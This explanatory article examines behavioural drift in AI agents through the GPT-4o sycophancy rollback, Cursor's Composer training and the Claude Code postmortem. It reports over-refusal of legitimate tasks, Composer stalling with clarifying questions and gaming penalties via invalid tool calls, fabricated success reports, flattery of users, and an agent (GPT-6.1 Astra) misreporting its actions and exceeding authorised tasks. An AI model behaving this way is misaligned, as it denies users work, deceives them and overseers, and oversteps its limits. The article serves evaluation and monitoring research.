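# Behavioural drift in deployed AI agents: over-refusal, needless tool use and confident confabulation

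## What behavioural drift is and why a pass rate can miss it

Behavioural drift is a lasting change in how an AI agent handles comparable work, relative to its own earlier behaviour. The agent may start declining requests it used to carry out, calling outside software more often than the work needs, or reporting results it never obtained. Its pass rate, the share of test tasks it completes correctly, can stay level despite these changes.

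An agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a web search, a database query or a terminal command, and reading their results. The model alone only reads and produces text. It keeps no memory between calls and cannot act, so the software around it, called the harness or sometimes the scaffold, provides the memory and carries out the actions. The harness holds the system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before any request), the tool definitions, the default settings, and the rules for what stays in the context, the limited stretch of text that the model can read at one time. In each round, the model reads the conversation so far and picks an action, and the harness runs it and adds the result to the conversation. This repeats until the model submits an answer or the time runs out. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents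 Are Systems, Not Models*, argue that evaluators should test this whole system, because the same model can perform quite differently in another configuration.

The trajectory is the full record of one task: messages, tool calls, results and any visible reasoning. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes it from the outcome, using the example of a flight-booking agent. The last message in the trajectory may read "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation.

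Pass/fail testing measures only the outcome. A grader, often a short program, compares the end state or final answer with the expected one, and the tester reports the share of tasks that pass. A program can grade thousands of runs cheaply, and the Anthropic engineers advise teams to grade what an agent produced rather than the path it took, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers did not foresee. But a steady pass rate does not show that the agent's behaviour has stayed the same.

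### Where a change can come from

The most obvious source of drift is the model. Companies keep training their models after release to score higher on some reward signal, and they can release new weights (the numbers that training adjusts) under the same product name. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) reviews earlier work that lists these vendor-controlled updates among the reasons ordinary regression testing suits such services poorly. Developers normally rerun their old tests when they change their own code, but a vendor can update the model without any change to that code.

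The harness can change even when the weights stay fixed. Wiedmann and colleagues gave agents four scientific tasks, such as estimating the redshift of galaxies from images, and varied how much the agent knew at the start, how long it could run, which size of model it used, whether its reasoning stayed in context and how firmly the prompt told it to check its own answer. The starting information affected the scores most. Telling the agent to verify its answer had little effect on how it did so, but a dedicated verification tool changed that behaviour substantially. An operator may therefore rewrite an instruction without changing the agent's behaviour, or add a tool and change it more than they expected.

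The systems and information an agent reaches through its tools can also change. A database may return its columns in a new order, a search engine may rank different pages first, or a company may rewrite its refund policy. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) treat steadiness under harmless changes like these as one component of reliability, which they measure separately from capability.

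Finally, an agent's own history can change what it does. This history may be notes it saved, a long conversation still in context, or a summary left by compaction, in which the harness replaces a long history with a shorter text to fit the context limit. In tests by Anthropic's engineers, Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by reading the version history left by earlier trials. *Agent Drift* (2026) gives rates of decline over hundreds of interactions, but the figures come from a simulation and are weak evidence of how often deployed agents change in this way.

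### Telling drift from chance and from lost ability

Any claim of drift needs a baseline, a record of how the agent behaved on similar work before the supposed change. The work must be similar because refusals will rise if customers begin to send riskier requests, even if the agent has not changed.

Chance must also be ruled out, and it causes a lot of variation. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 software-repair tasks. With the configuration unchanged, pass rates varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs. Runs still differed at temperature zero, which in theory removes chance from the model's choice of words. Trajectories often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and these small differences grew into different solution strategies. Wiedmann and colleagues likewise attribute about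 54% of the variance in their scores to repeating the same configuration. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) calls this variation between runs "baseline behavioural drift", but "random variation" is a clearer name because it leaves "drift" to mean a change that persists across many runs.

Behavioural drift also differs from loss of capability. A model's capability is what it can do when someone prompts it well, while its behaviour is what it does with the prompts it actually gets. This distinction was central to a dispute in 2023.

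### ChatGPT between March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models behind ChatGPT. The researchers gave both versions of each model the same prompts, at a low temperature and with the default system prompt, on eight sets of tasks ranging from arithmetic to a medical exam. They scored each task and also recorded the length of the replies and how often the two versions gave different final answers to the same prompt.

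Out of 100 sensitive questions that the models were not supposed to answer, GPT-4 answered 21% directly in March and 5% in June, which is arguably an improvement (GPT-3.5 rose from 2% to 8%). But GPT-4's response rate on 1,506 multiple-choice questions from public opinion polls also fell, from 97.6% to 22.1%. GPT-3.5 still answered almost all of the poll questions, but 27% of its answers changed. For this test, the researchers ran each version twice to check for chance. Between runs, 2.8% of the answers changed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so randomness cannot account for most of the 27%.

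In the code test, Chen and colleagues gave the models 50 easy programming problems and sent each reply straight to an online judge. The share of GPT-4's replies that ran and passed fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version had started to wrap its code in Markdown quote marks, despite being told to give only the code, and the judge could not run the result. Once the researchers removed the extra text, the score rose from 52% in March to 70% in June, so GPT-4 had become better at solving the problems. Software that fed its replies directly to an interpreter would still have lost about four of every five successes.

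That second measurement came only in a revision. After the first version appeared, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that it had shown a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. They argued that models get their capabilities from pre-training, which takes months and which companies do not repeat for a given model, while the much cheaper fine-tuning that follows continues regularly and shapes behaviour. Behaviour should therefore change while capability stays mostly the same.

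Narayanan and Kapoor also found a flaw in the paper's most alarming result, an apparent collapse in GPT-4's ability to tell whether a number is prime. The original test used only prime numbers. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". Neither version did the divisions needed to check.

Chen and colleagues then added composites, and accuracy still fell, from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out every number with a factor below 30, but Chen and colleagues drew from all composites in their range. Many of these are even or end in 5, and the March version handled such cases correctly, so the two versions probably did differ on the easy numbers. The most likely cause is still behavioural. The June version skipped the step-by-step working that the prompt asked for,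 and the average GPT-4 reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. When the prompt did not ask for working, the scores were closer, at 59.6% in March and 51.0% in June.

The objection largely holds for capability, but Narayanan and Kapoor did not conclude that the change was harmless. People who build on a model put a lot of effort into finding prompts that work, and those prompts can stop working when the model's behaviour shifts, even if it still has the underlying ability.

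Most of the study concerns single replies. Its one agent test used a question-answering harness from the LangChain software library, and GPT-4's rate of exactly correct answers rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. In one March example, the model found the right answer but gave it in a format the harness could not read. A large jump in an agent's score can therefore partly reflect how well the model works with the harness.

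### Refusing, over-tooling and making things up

Over-refusal means declining, stalling on or escalating a legitimate task that the agent has authority to do. For example, a shop's support agent might hand a customer to a human for a routine return that is well inside the return period. Refusals that the operator wants do not count, so measuring over-refusal requires someone to judge whether each request was legitimate, as well as counting refusals.

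Over-tooling, which research papers call tool overuse, means calling tools when the call adds nothing. Andrew Donheiser, in a 2026 article for the software company Red Hat, imagines an agent that passes all its unit tests but, in use, runs a web search whenever somebody types "Hello". Unit tests miss this because they replace the model with canned replies, so they never test its choice of tool. Anthropic's engineers faced this problem when they added web search to Claude. They had to test both questions that need a search, such as the weather, and questions that do not, such as who founded Apple, because a test set with only the first kind rewards an agent that searches for everything.

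Confident confabulation means stating an invented fact, action or result as if it were known or done, as when the booking agent says it has booked a flight but the database holds no reservation. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls such cases false success, and reports that confident wording also misleads language models that grade the runs. The honest alternative is abstention, which means saying "I don't know" or stopping to ask. A grader that checks only for the reservation gives confabulation and abstention the same mark.

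### The same 800 passes, twice

Suppose an agent does 1,000 comparable tasks in each of two months. These numbers are invented.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passed | 800 | 800 |
| Failed: refused a legitimate task | 20 | 60 |
| Failed: fabricated a result | 60 | 110 |
| Failed: reported the failure honestly | 120 | 30 |
| Tool calls per passed task | 6 | 11 |

The pass rate is 800/1,000, or 80%, in both months. Each month therefore had 200 failures, but the pass rate does not show how they were divided among the three categories. There are 20,301 possible splits, and all of them give 80%. The pass rate also does not count tool calls.

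The agent now refuses three times as many legitimate requests, and the share of failures it reports honestly has fallen from 60% to 15%. Suppose also that every fabrication comes with a claim that the work is done. In the first month the agent makes 860 such claims, of which 60 are false, about 7%. In the second it makes 910, of which 110 are false, about 12%. Users have to try again after an honest failure, but after a fabricated success they lose whatever they build on it before somebody notices. The agent also made 83% more tool calls for the same number of passes, up from 4,800 in the first month to 8,800 in the second.

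The pass rate also doesn't show which tasks passed. If both months used the same 1,000 tasks, as many as 200 could have gone from pass to fail while another 200 went from fail to pass. Smaller exchanges do occur in practice. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical questions and then testing it on four other subjects. Accuracy rose by 0.05 points, while 3.56% of the answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% went from wrong to right. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compares successive versions of somewhat larger Llama and Qwen models and finds that 21% of test items reliably changed with a minor update and 28% with a new generation. Whether the most capable models change as much is an open question. On the medical exam in the ChatGPT study, GPT-3.5 lost 0.8 points of accuracy, but 27.9% of its answers changed.

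A pass rate also doesn't show how the agent reached its result. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls a run a "corrupt success" if it reaches the correct end state but breaks the required procedure, and reports that about 27% of GPT-5's successes on simulated tasks were corrupt.

### What logs add: the airline benchmark

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case against grading by outcome alone in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. Log analysis here means the systematic study of an agent's inputs, steps and outputs. They argue that a benchmark score by itself poorly supports each of the three inferences people draw from it: that the agent has the ability in question, that the ability will be useful in practice, and that the agent is safe to deploy.

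Pass rates have been misleading in published evaluations. In a hacking test, agents found the answers in online write-ups, which inflated their score. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute underestimated some models because the grader counted it as inability when a model refused a task or quietly stopped engaging with it. Customer-service agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount, a mistake that is scored the same as a harmless one.

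As a detailed case study, the researchers examined 13 models on τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent deals with a simulated customer, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and has to follow a written policy. They measured pass^5, the share of tasks that an agent gets right on all five of five attempts. They read the logs with the help of LLM judges (language models that label or score another model's trajectories), then checked every task by hand. Half of the 50 tasks were faulty: nine had an answer key that conflicted with the policy, eight gave ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Without those tasks, the average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. These averages imply a pass^5 of only about 1.6% on the faulty tasks. The search for faults started from tasks that almost every agent failed, so some of the increase may come from that starting point.

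In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer was told to press the agent for something the policy forbids. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly equal pass^5 scores, yet GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade. This comparison covers two models on a few tasks, uses labels from an LLM judge, and doesn't follow one agent over time. But if two agents with similar scores can differ this much, two versions of one agent can too.

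Kirgis and colleagues respond to several objections to log analysis. One is that better benchmarks would make it unnecessary. They reply that designers cannot foresee every shortcut, especially on long tasks with loosely defined success. Another objection is that only results matter, so a success by an unexpected route still counts. They reply that a test exists to predict what the agent will do elsewhere, and a success that depends on a quirk of the test may not carry over to another harness or model. This is a fair point about prediction, but it gives no reason to penalise an unexpected route that does carry over.

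The hardest objection to answer is that LLM judges bring back the unreliability they were meant to remove. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specified behaviour in a finished log is much easier than acting well over thousands of steps. Their own figures only partly support this. They identified 25 faulty tasks by hand. GPT-5 as judge flagged 35 tasks and caught 92% of the faulty ones, but about a third of its flags were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33 and caught 96%, with about a quarter of its flags wrong. Human reviewers did not fully agree either, as a separate manual review by Amazon's AGI group matched theirs on 41 of the 50 tasks. An LLM judge with that record is useful for finding trajectories worth reading, but its raw counts need a human check before anyone treats them as a measurement.

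## How user approval changed GPT-4o in April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, is one of the best-documented cases of a behaviour change that release tests missed. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with them too readily, and sometimes encouraged their anger or impulsive decisions.

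OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short notice dated 29 April, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, described the training and the release checks more fully.

### What the update changed

OpenAI updates ChatGPT's models by repeating post-training, the stage that shapes how an already trained model responds. Engineers first fine-tune the model on examples of good responses. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and user approval. The model's behaviour depends on which signals the engineers include and how they weight them.

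The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. One was an extra reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs data probably increased sycophancy further, because users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. OpenAI attributes less of the effect to memory, which carries information about a user between conversations. The company had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

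Nathan Lambert, who writes about how companies train language models, infers in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025) that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that reinforcement learning then pushed GPT-4o too far towards answers that model scored highly. He also cites the researcher John Schulman, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the person who writes the prompt also rates the answer. ChatGPT's thumbs buttons collect ratings from the users who wrote the prompts.

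### How a second reward can reverse a ranking

In an invented example, a user asks for an opinion on a business plan. Answer A explains a serious flaw in the plan. Answer B mentions the flaw briefly and praises everything else. The main reward gives A 0.8 and B 0.7, while the approval reward gives A 0.4 and B 0.8. If training adds the approval reward with weight w, A's total is 0.8 + 0.4w and B's is 0.7 + 0.8w.

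| Weight on approval (w) | Total for A | Total for B | Training favours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.70 | A |
| 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.86 | A |
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.90 | neither |
| 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.94 | B |

B wins when 0.4w is greater than 0.1, which means w must be above 0.25. A still scores higher on the main reward, but that no longer determines the result. Both answers mention the flaw, so a test that checks only whether an answer mentions it passes both.

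The example also shows how changes that look harmless separately can cause a problem together. Suppose the approval weight is 0.2, which is too low for B to win, and another change makes the main reward slightly more lenient towards flattery, raising B's score to 0.75. Without the approval reward, A would still win by 0.80 to 0.75, but with both changes B wins by 0.91 to 0.88.

OpenAI published no weights, so outsiders cannot check how closely the real case resembled this one. It also called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account describes an experiment in which OpenAI retrained the model without the thumbs signal. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, provides some support for the explanation. It reports that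 OpenAI's teams examined the update afterwards and concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

But the harness may have contributed too. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes OpenAI model designer Aidan McLaughlin as saying the update launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". The thumbs signal is a likely cause, but nobody has published an estimate of how much of the change it produced.

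### What each release check showed

OpenAI put the update through four kinds of check. One was offline evaluation, which uses prepared sets of prompts to test areas such as maths, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the evaluations used for release decisions tracked sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged it. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but had not made this work part of the release process. Its competitor Anthropic developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

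OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a release, but they focused on the harm a malicious user might do with the model's help. They also covered answers to high-stakes questions about suicide and health. OpenAI reports no failure on these evaluations for this update. It also had some tests for hallucination and deception, but used them mostly to track progress.

In the A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users to compare it with the existing one. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred this version's responses to those of the other candidates and were more likely to return to it daily. However, OpenAI's A/B tests partly measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of data used for the new reward. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would probably do well on this measure. The result was therefore poor evidence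 that the answers had improved, even though users seemed to approve of them.

Only the spot checks pointed to a problem. In these checks, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", experienced staff talk to a new model and judge how it behaves. According to OpenAI, some testers said the model felt slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The two accounts conflict on whether staff had named the problem before release.

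### Why the testers lost the argument

Some testers had a subjective objection to the update, but its evaluations and A/B test results were good. OpenAI released it because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. Lambert thinks the choice came naturally to people whose job is to raise measurable scores. He estimates that the checks produced something like hundreds of signals, which made it easy to assume that they covered everything important. The testers had no sycophancy score to support their objection.

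Commercial pressure may also have played a part. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI. Lambert rejects the suspicion that OpenAI made the model sycophantic on purpose, and says that the people who train model behaviour at the large companies are not thinking about user retention. Both accounts can be right, because engagement figures can influence which version the company releases even if the staff who train the model are not trying to increase engagement.

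### The rollback and the promised changes

OpenAI watched early use for two days and concluded by Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI described the restored version, which dated from late March, as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was also sycophantic. OpenAI did not want to go back further because the March version was better at maths, science and coding than earlier ones. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as writing that "the last couple of" updates had made the personality too sycophantic. GPT-4o therefore became more sycophantic over at least two updates, and anyone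 who used the March version as the baseline would have underestimated the change.

In its second account, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for some updates, and said it would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

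### From a chat model to agents

GPT-4o's fault was flattering people in conversation, but a coding agent has other ways to please its users or avoid their disapproval. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions to its work on their projects. Cursor turns these reactions into rewards and can release a new version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, this training made Composer's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the code and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

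The same training also produced two unwanted habits. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as negative. Part of the reward also depended on Composer's edits, and it received no penalty for code it had not written, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. A clarifying question is often the right response to an ambiguous request, but this incentive never reversed, and the editing rate would have fallen steeply without intervention. Jackson and colleagues say they caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

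Composer shows that rewards drawn from users can change how an agent works, including how often it stalls. Its problems came from gaps in how Cursor calculated the reward, whereas in GPT-4o's case users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings reflected real approval but were a poor guide to quality. Rewards from other sources can also favour guessing over abstaining, or tool calls that add nothing.

A later case shows that a reward can also change behaviour gradually. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's growing habit of mentioning goblins and similar creatures in metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, its use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%, and it rose again in later models. OpenAI began an investigation after users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed the creatures asked colleagues to include them.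 No failing evaluation had revealed the habit.

The habit came from a reward for "Nerdy", an optional playful personality. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as elsewhere. OpenAI compared training outputs for the same problems and found that the Nerdy reward tended to favour those with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets audited. The habit also spread beyond Nerdy, with mentions rising during training by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. OpenAI also found many examples containing the words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and thinks reusing model outputs as training data helped reinforce the habit.

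This is stronger evidence of cause than OpenAI published for the April update, because it compares how one identified reward scored different answers to the same problem. The habit was mostly harmless, but it persisted through several models, and GPT-5.5 had already started training when OpenAI found the source. The company had to add an instruction against mentioning goblins to Codex, its coding agent.

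### Measuring sycophancy since the rollback

By August 2025, OpenAI had scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). When it then tested the models on prepared messages that could draw out a bad response, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040 (lower is better). In early A/B tests with real users, the fast model gave sycophantic responses 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paid users. The GPT-4o in this comparison was not the withdrawn April version, so the figures do not show how large the April change was.

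Training against a score can also teach a model to score well without removing the behaviour being measured. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the system card, accepts that reducing blatant flattery is a large improvement in the short term, but warns that such training may eventually produce flattery that people don't notice. The card's description of the test does not say whether the scoring method used in training also produced the reported results. If it did, the test could miss this kind of flattery.

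Outside research is somewhat reassuring. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that researchers from City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. It also reports that Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce delusional beliefs or encourage unhealthy dependence. Sycophancy can contribute to both problems, but neither measures it directly.

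OpenAI has also added tests for emotional reliance, which its release process did not cover in April. It built them around cases its existing models handled badly, so the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* cautions that the tests' error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. According to the GPT-5.1 system card, OpenAI uses live measurements to see how common a problem is and to track shifts in user behaviour, and reserves offline tests for conversations close to the worst case.

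The pressure to please users has continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer version was not connecting with users, and that a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### Blocking a release over behaviour

OpenAI now reports how its agents behave as well as what they can do. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, includes tests of whether the model stays within what its user has authorised. Later that month, the company shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back.

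NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model had improved in other ways. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less prone to give up when a task became hard. OpenAI still cancelled the debut, whereas in April 2025 good results elsewhere outweighed the testers' doubts about GPT-4o.

The decision fits OpenAI's promise to treat deception and reliability as reasons to block a launch. But The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that Jain also said the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. OpenAI therefore had measurements to support the decision, whereas in April 2025 it would have had to trust its testers' impressions over good scores.

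## Why Claude Code's work changed between February and April 2026

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads and edits a software project's files, runs terminal commands, and can work for half an hour or more without supervision. In the spring of 2026, many programmers complained that it had got worse. They said it failed to follow instructions, took inappropriate shortcuts and made more mistakes on complex work (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic traced these complaints to the harness, the software around the model, whereas the sycophantic GPT-4o was a new version of the model itself.

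In its postmortem of 23 April 2026, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic identified three separate changes that had affected Claude Code's work.

| Change | Active | Models affected | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Shorter waits |
| Earlier reasoning discarded on every turn (a bug) | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Faster, cheaper return to idle sessions |
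| Text between tool calls limited to 25 words | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Shorter output |

The changes also affected two related products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork. Anthropic says the changes did not affect its API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to the models.

### Less reasoning by default

Claude can write out intermediate reasoning, which Anthropic calls thinking, before it answers or calls a tool. More thinking usually improves the output, but it takes longer and uses up more of a customer's allowance. Claude Code has an effort setting that controls this trade-off, and it sends the setting to the model with each request. When Anthropic changes the default, the agent's behaviour changes for everyone who has not chosen an effort level.

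Anthropic set the default effort level to high when it released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February. Some users found that the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic made medium the default on 4 March and explained the change in a dialog box.

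The evaluations measured a small loss from this change, and Anthropic decided that the speed was worth it. But an average over many tasks can hide a larger loss on the hard ones, where reasoning probably matters most. An observational study, *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (Mehta, 2026), also links effort to whether an agent's code works the first time.

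Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added a notice at startup and a visible effort selector, and brought back "ultrathink", a keyword that raises the effort for one turn, but most people stayed on medium. One programmer wrote on the forum Hacker News that he had not known about the new default until the output got much worse, and that repairing the damage took him about a day. According to Fortune, an Anthropic spokesperson pointed out that the company had listed the change in its release notes. On 7 April, Anthropic restored high effort as the default.

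### A bug that discarded earlier reasoning

Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation history, so at each step the model can read why it made its earlier edits and tool calls. On 26 March, Anthropic changed how Claude Code handled sessions that had been idle for more than an hour.

Anthropic made the change to reduce costs. When requests follow each other closely, prompt caching lets Anthropic's servers reuse their processed copy of the conversation and process only what is new. After a long pause, the servers have deleted that copy and must process the whole history again. Anthropic wanted to shorten the first request after a pause by removing old reasoning, then go back to sending the full reasoning.

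But once a session had been idle for an hour, the removal stayed on, and every later request kept only the most recent block of reasoning.

Suppose an agent is repairing a login page. It traces the fault to a shared settings file, but another program depends on that file, so it decides to fix the page another way. When the programmer returns from lunch, the agent can still see the files it read and the edits it made, but after a few more steps it can no longer see why it left the settings file alone. It might investigate the same fault again, or edit the file. If she sends a message while a tool is running, that starts a new turn and removes even the reasoning about the current step.

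Anthropic attributes the forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices that users reported to this bug. It also believes the bug made customers reach their usage limits sooner. Each request now differed from the stored copy of the conversation, so the servers had to reprocess more of it, which made the affected sessions more expensive even though the change was meant to save money.

The faulty code got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by Anthropic's staff. A test that runs straight through a fresh session cannot trigger a fault that needs an hour's pause. Two unrelated changes also hid the fault. One was a message-queuing experiment that ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version.

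Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and released the fix on 10 April. Its engineers later ran their automated reviewer on the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could also read the related code repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not.

### Twenty-five words between tool calls

Opus 4.7 tends to write more than its predecessor, which Anthropic says makes it smarter on hard problems. While preparing Claude Code for the new model, engineers added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100, unless the task needed more detail. They tested the prompt internally for several weeks, saw no decline in the evaluations they had chosen, and released it with Opus 4.7 on 16 April.

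Anthropic does not explain how a word limit made the code worse. One plausible reason is that the text an agent writes between tool calls stays in its context and serves as notes on what it has found and what it plans to do. With shorter notes, the model has less to work from at the next step.

Engineers found the damage only when they investigated the complaints. They removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did, a method called ablation, and ran a broader set of evaluations than before the release. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

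This is moderate evidence that the line did harm. Anthropic does not name the evaluation, give the number of tasks, or say whether 3% means percentage points. Bjarnason and colleagues saw differences of about this size between runs of an unchanged agent, so one such drop among several evaluations could be chance, though that is less likely when two models show it. Anthropic also says the line did harm in combination with other prompt changes, which would make its separate effect harder to measure.

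Users were unlikely to identify this cause themselves. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists dozens of changes for 16 April, including a new effort level for Opus 4.7, but not the length limit. Anyone whose results got worse that day would naturally have blamed the new model.

### Why Anthropic could not reproduce the complaints

Anthropic started investigating in early March, but at first it could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. Neither its evaluations nor its employees' use of Claude Code reproduced the reported problems.

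Anthropic's employees were often using a different version of Claude Code from the one customers had. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026), a transcript of a public conversation, Willison notes that features go to Anthropic's staff first. This is a sensible way to find faults in new features, but it makes staff a poor sample of customers' experience, and an internal experiment can hide a fault that customers have.

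Outside testing could also miss problems. Marginlab ran Claude Code on 50 software-repair tasks a day, according to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*. FeedBagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* says the tracker aims to detect statistically significant declines. When programmers were arguing about the decline in April, one pointed out that the tracker showed nothing abnormal. But 50 tasks are too few to reveal a 3% drop in a day, and the tracker could not have encountered the caching bug unless its sessions were left idle for an hour.

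Anthropic has promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version, to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every system prompt change, and to roll out more gradually any change that might reduce intelligence. The wider evaluations would probably have caught the length limit, but not necessarily the caching bug, which the display change hid from staff even in the public version. Rajesh Jethwa, a software executive quoted by LeadDev, welcomed the postmortem but pointed out that it came about seven weeks after the first change.

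### How separate steps looked like one decline

The three changes each started and ended on specific days, but Anthropic says together they looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation" because each affected different sessions on a different schedule.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that 10% of sessions normally go badly. Lower effort adds 5 percentage points for people who use the default setting, the caching bug adds 20 points for people who leave sessions idle, and the length limit adds 3 points for everyone. Users fall into three groups:

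| Sessions that go badly | Default effort, no long pauses (60% of sessions) | High effort, long pauses (20%) | High effort, no long pauses (20%) | All sessions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before 4 March | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 to 25 March | 15% | 10% | 10% | 13% |
| 26 March to 6 April | 15% | 30% | 10% | 17% |
| 7 to 9 April | 10% | 30% | 10% | 14% |
| 10 to 15 April | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
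| 16 to 19 April | 13% | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| From 20 April | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Nobody in this example experiences a gradual decline. But an analyst who averages all sessions by calendar week, starting on 23 February, gets 10.0%, 12.1%, 13.0%, 13.0%, 15.3% and 17.0%, which looks like a slow decline over five weeks. Weekly averaging blurs the steps because some of them fall midweek. In practice they blur further because people install updates on different days.

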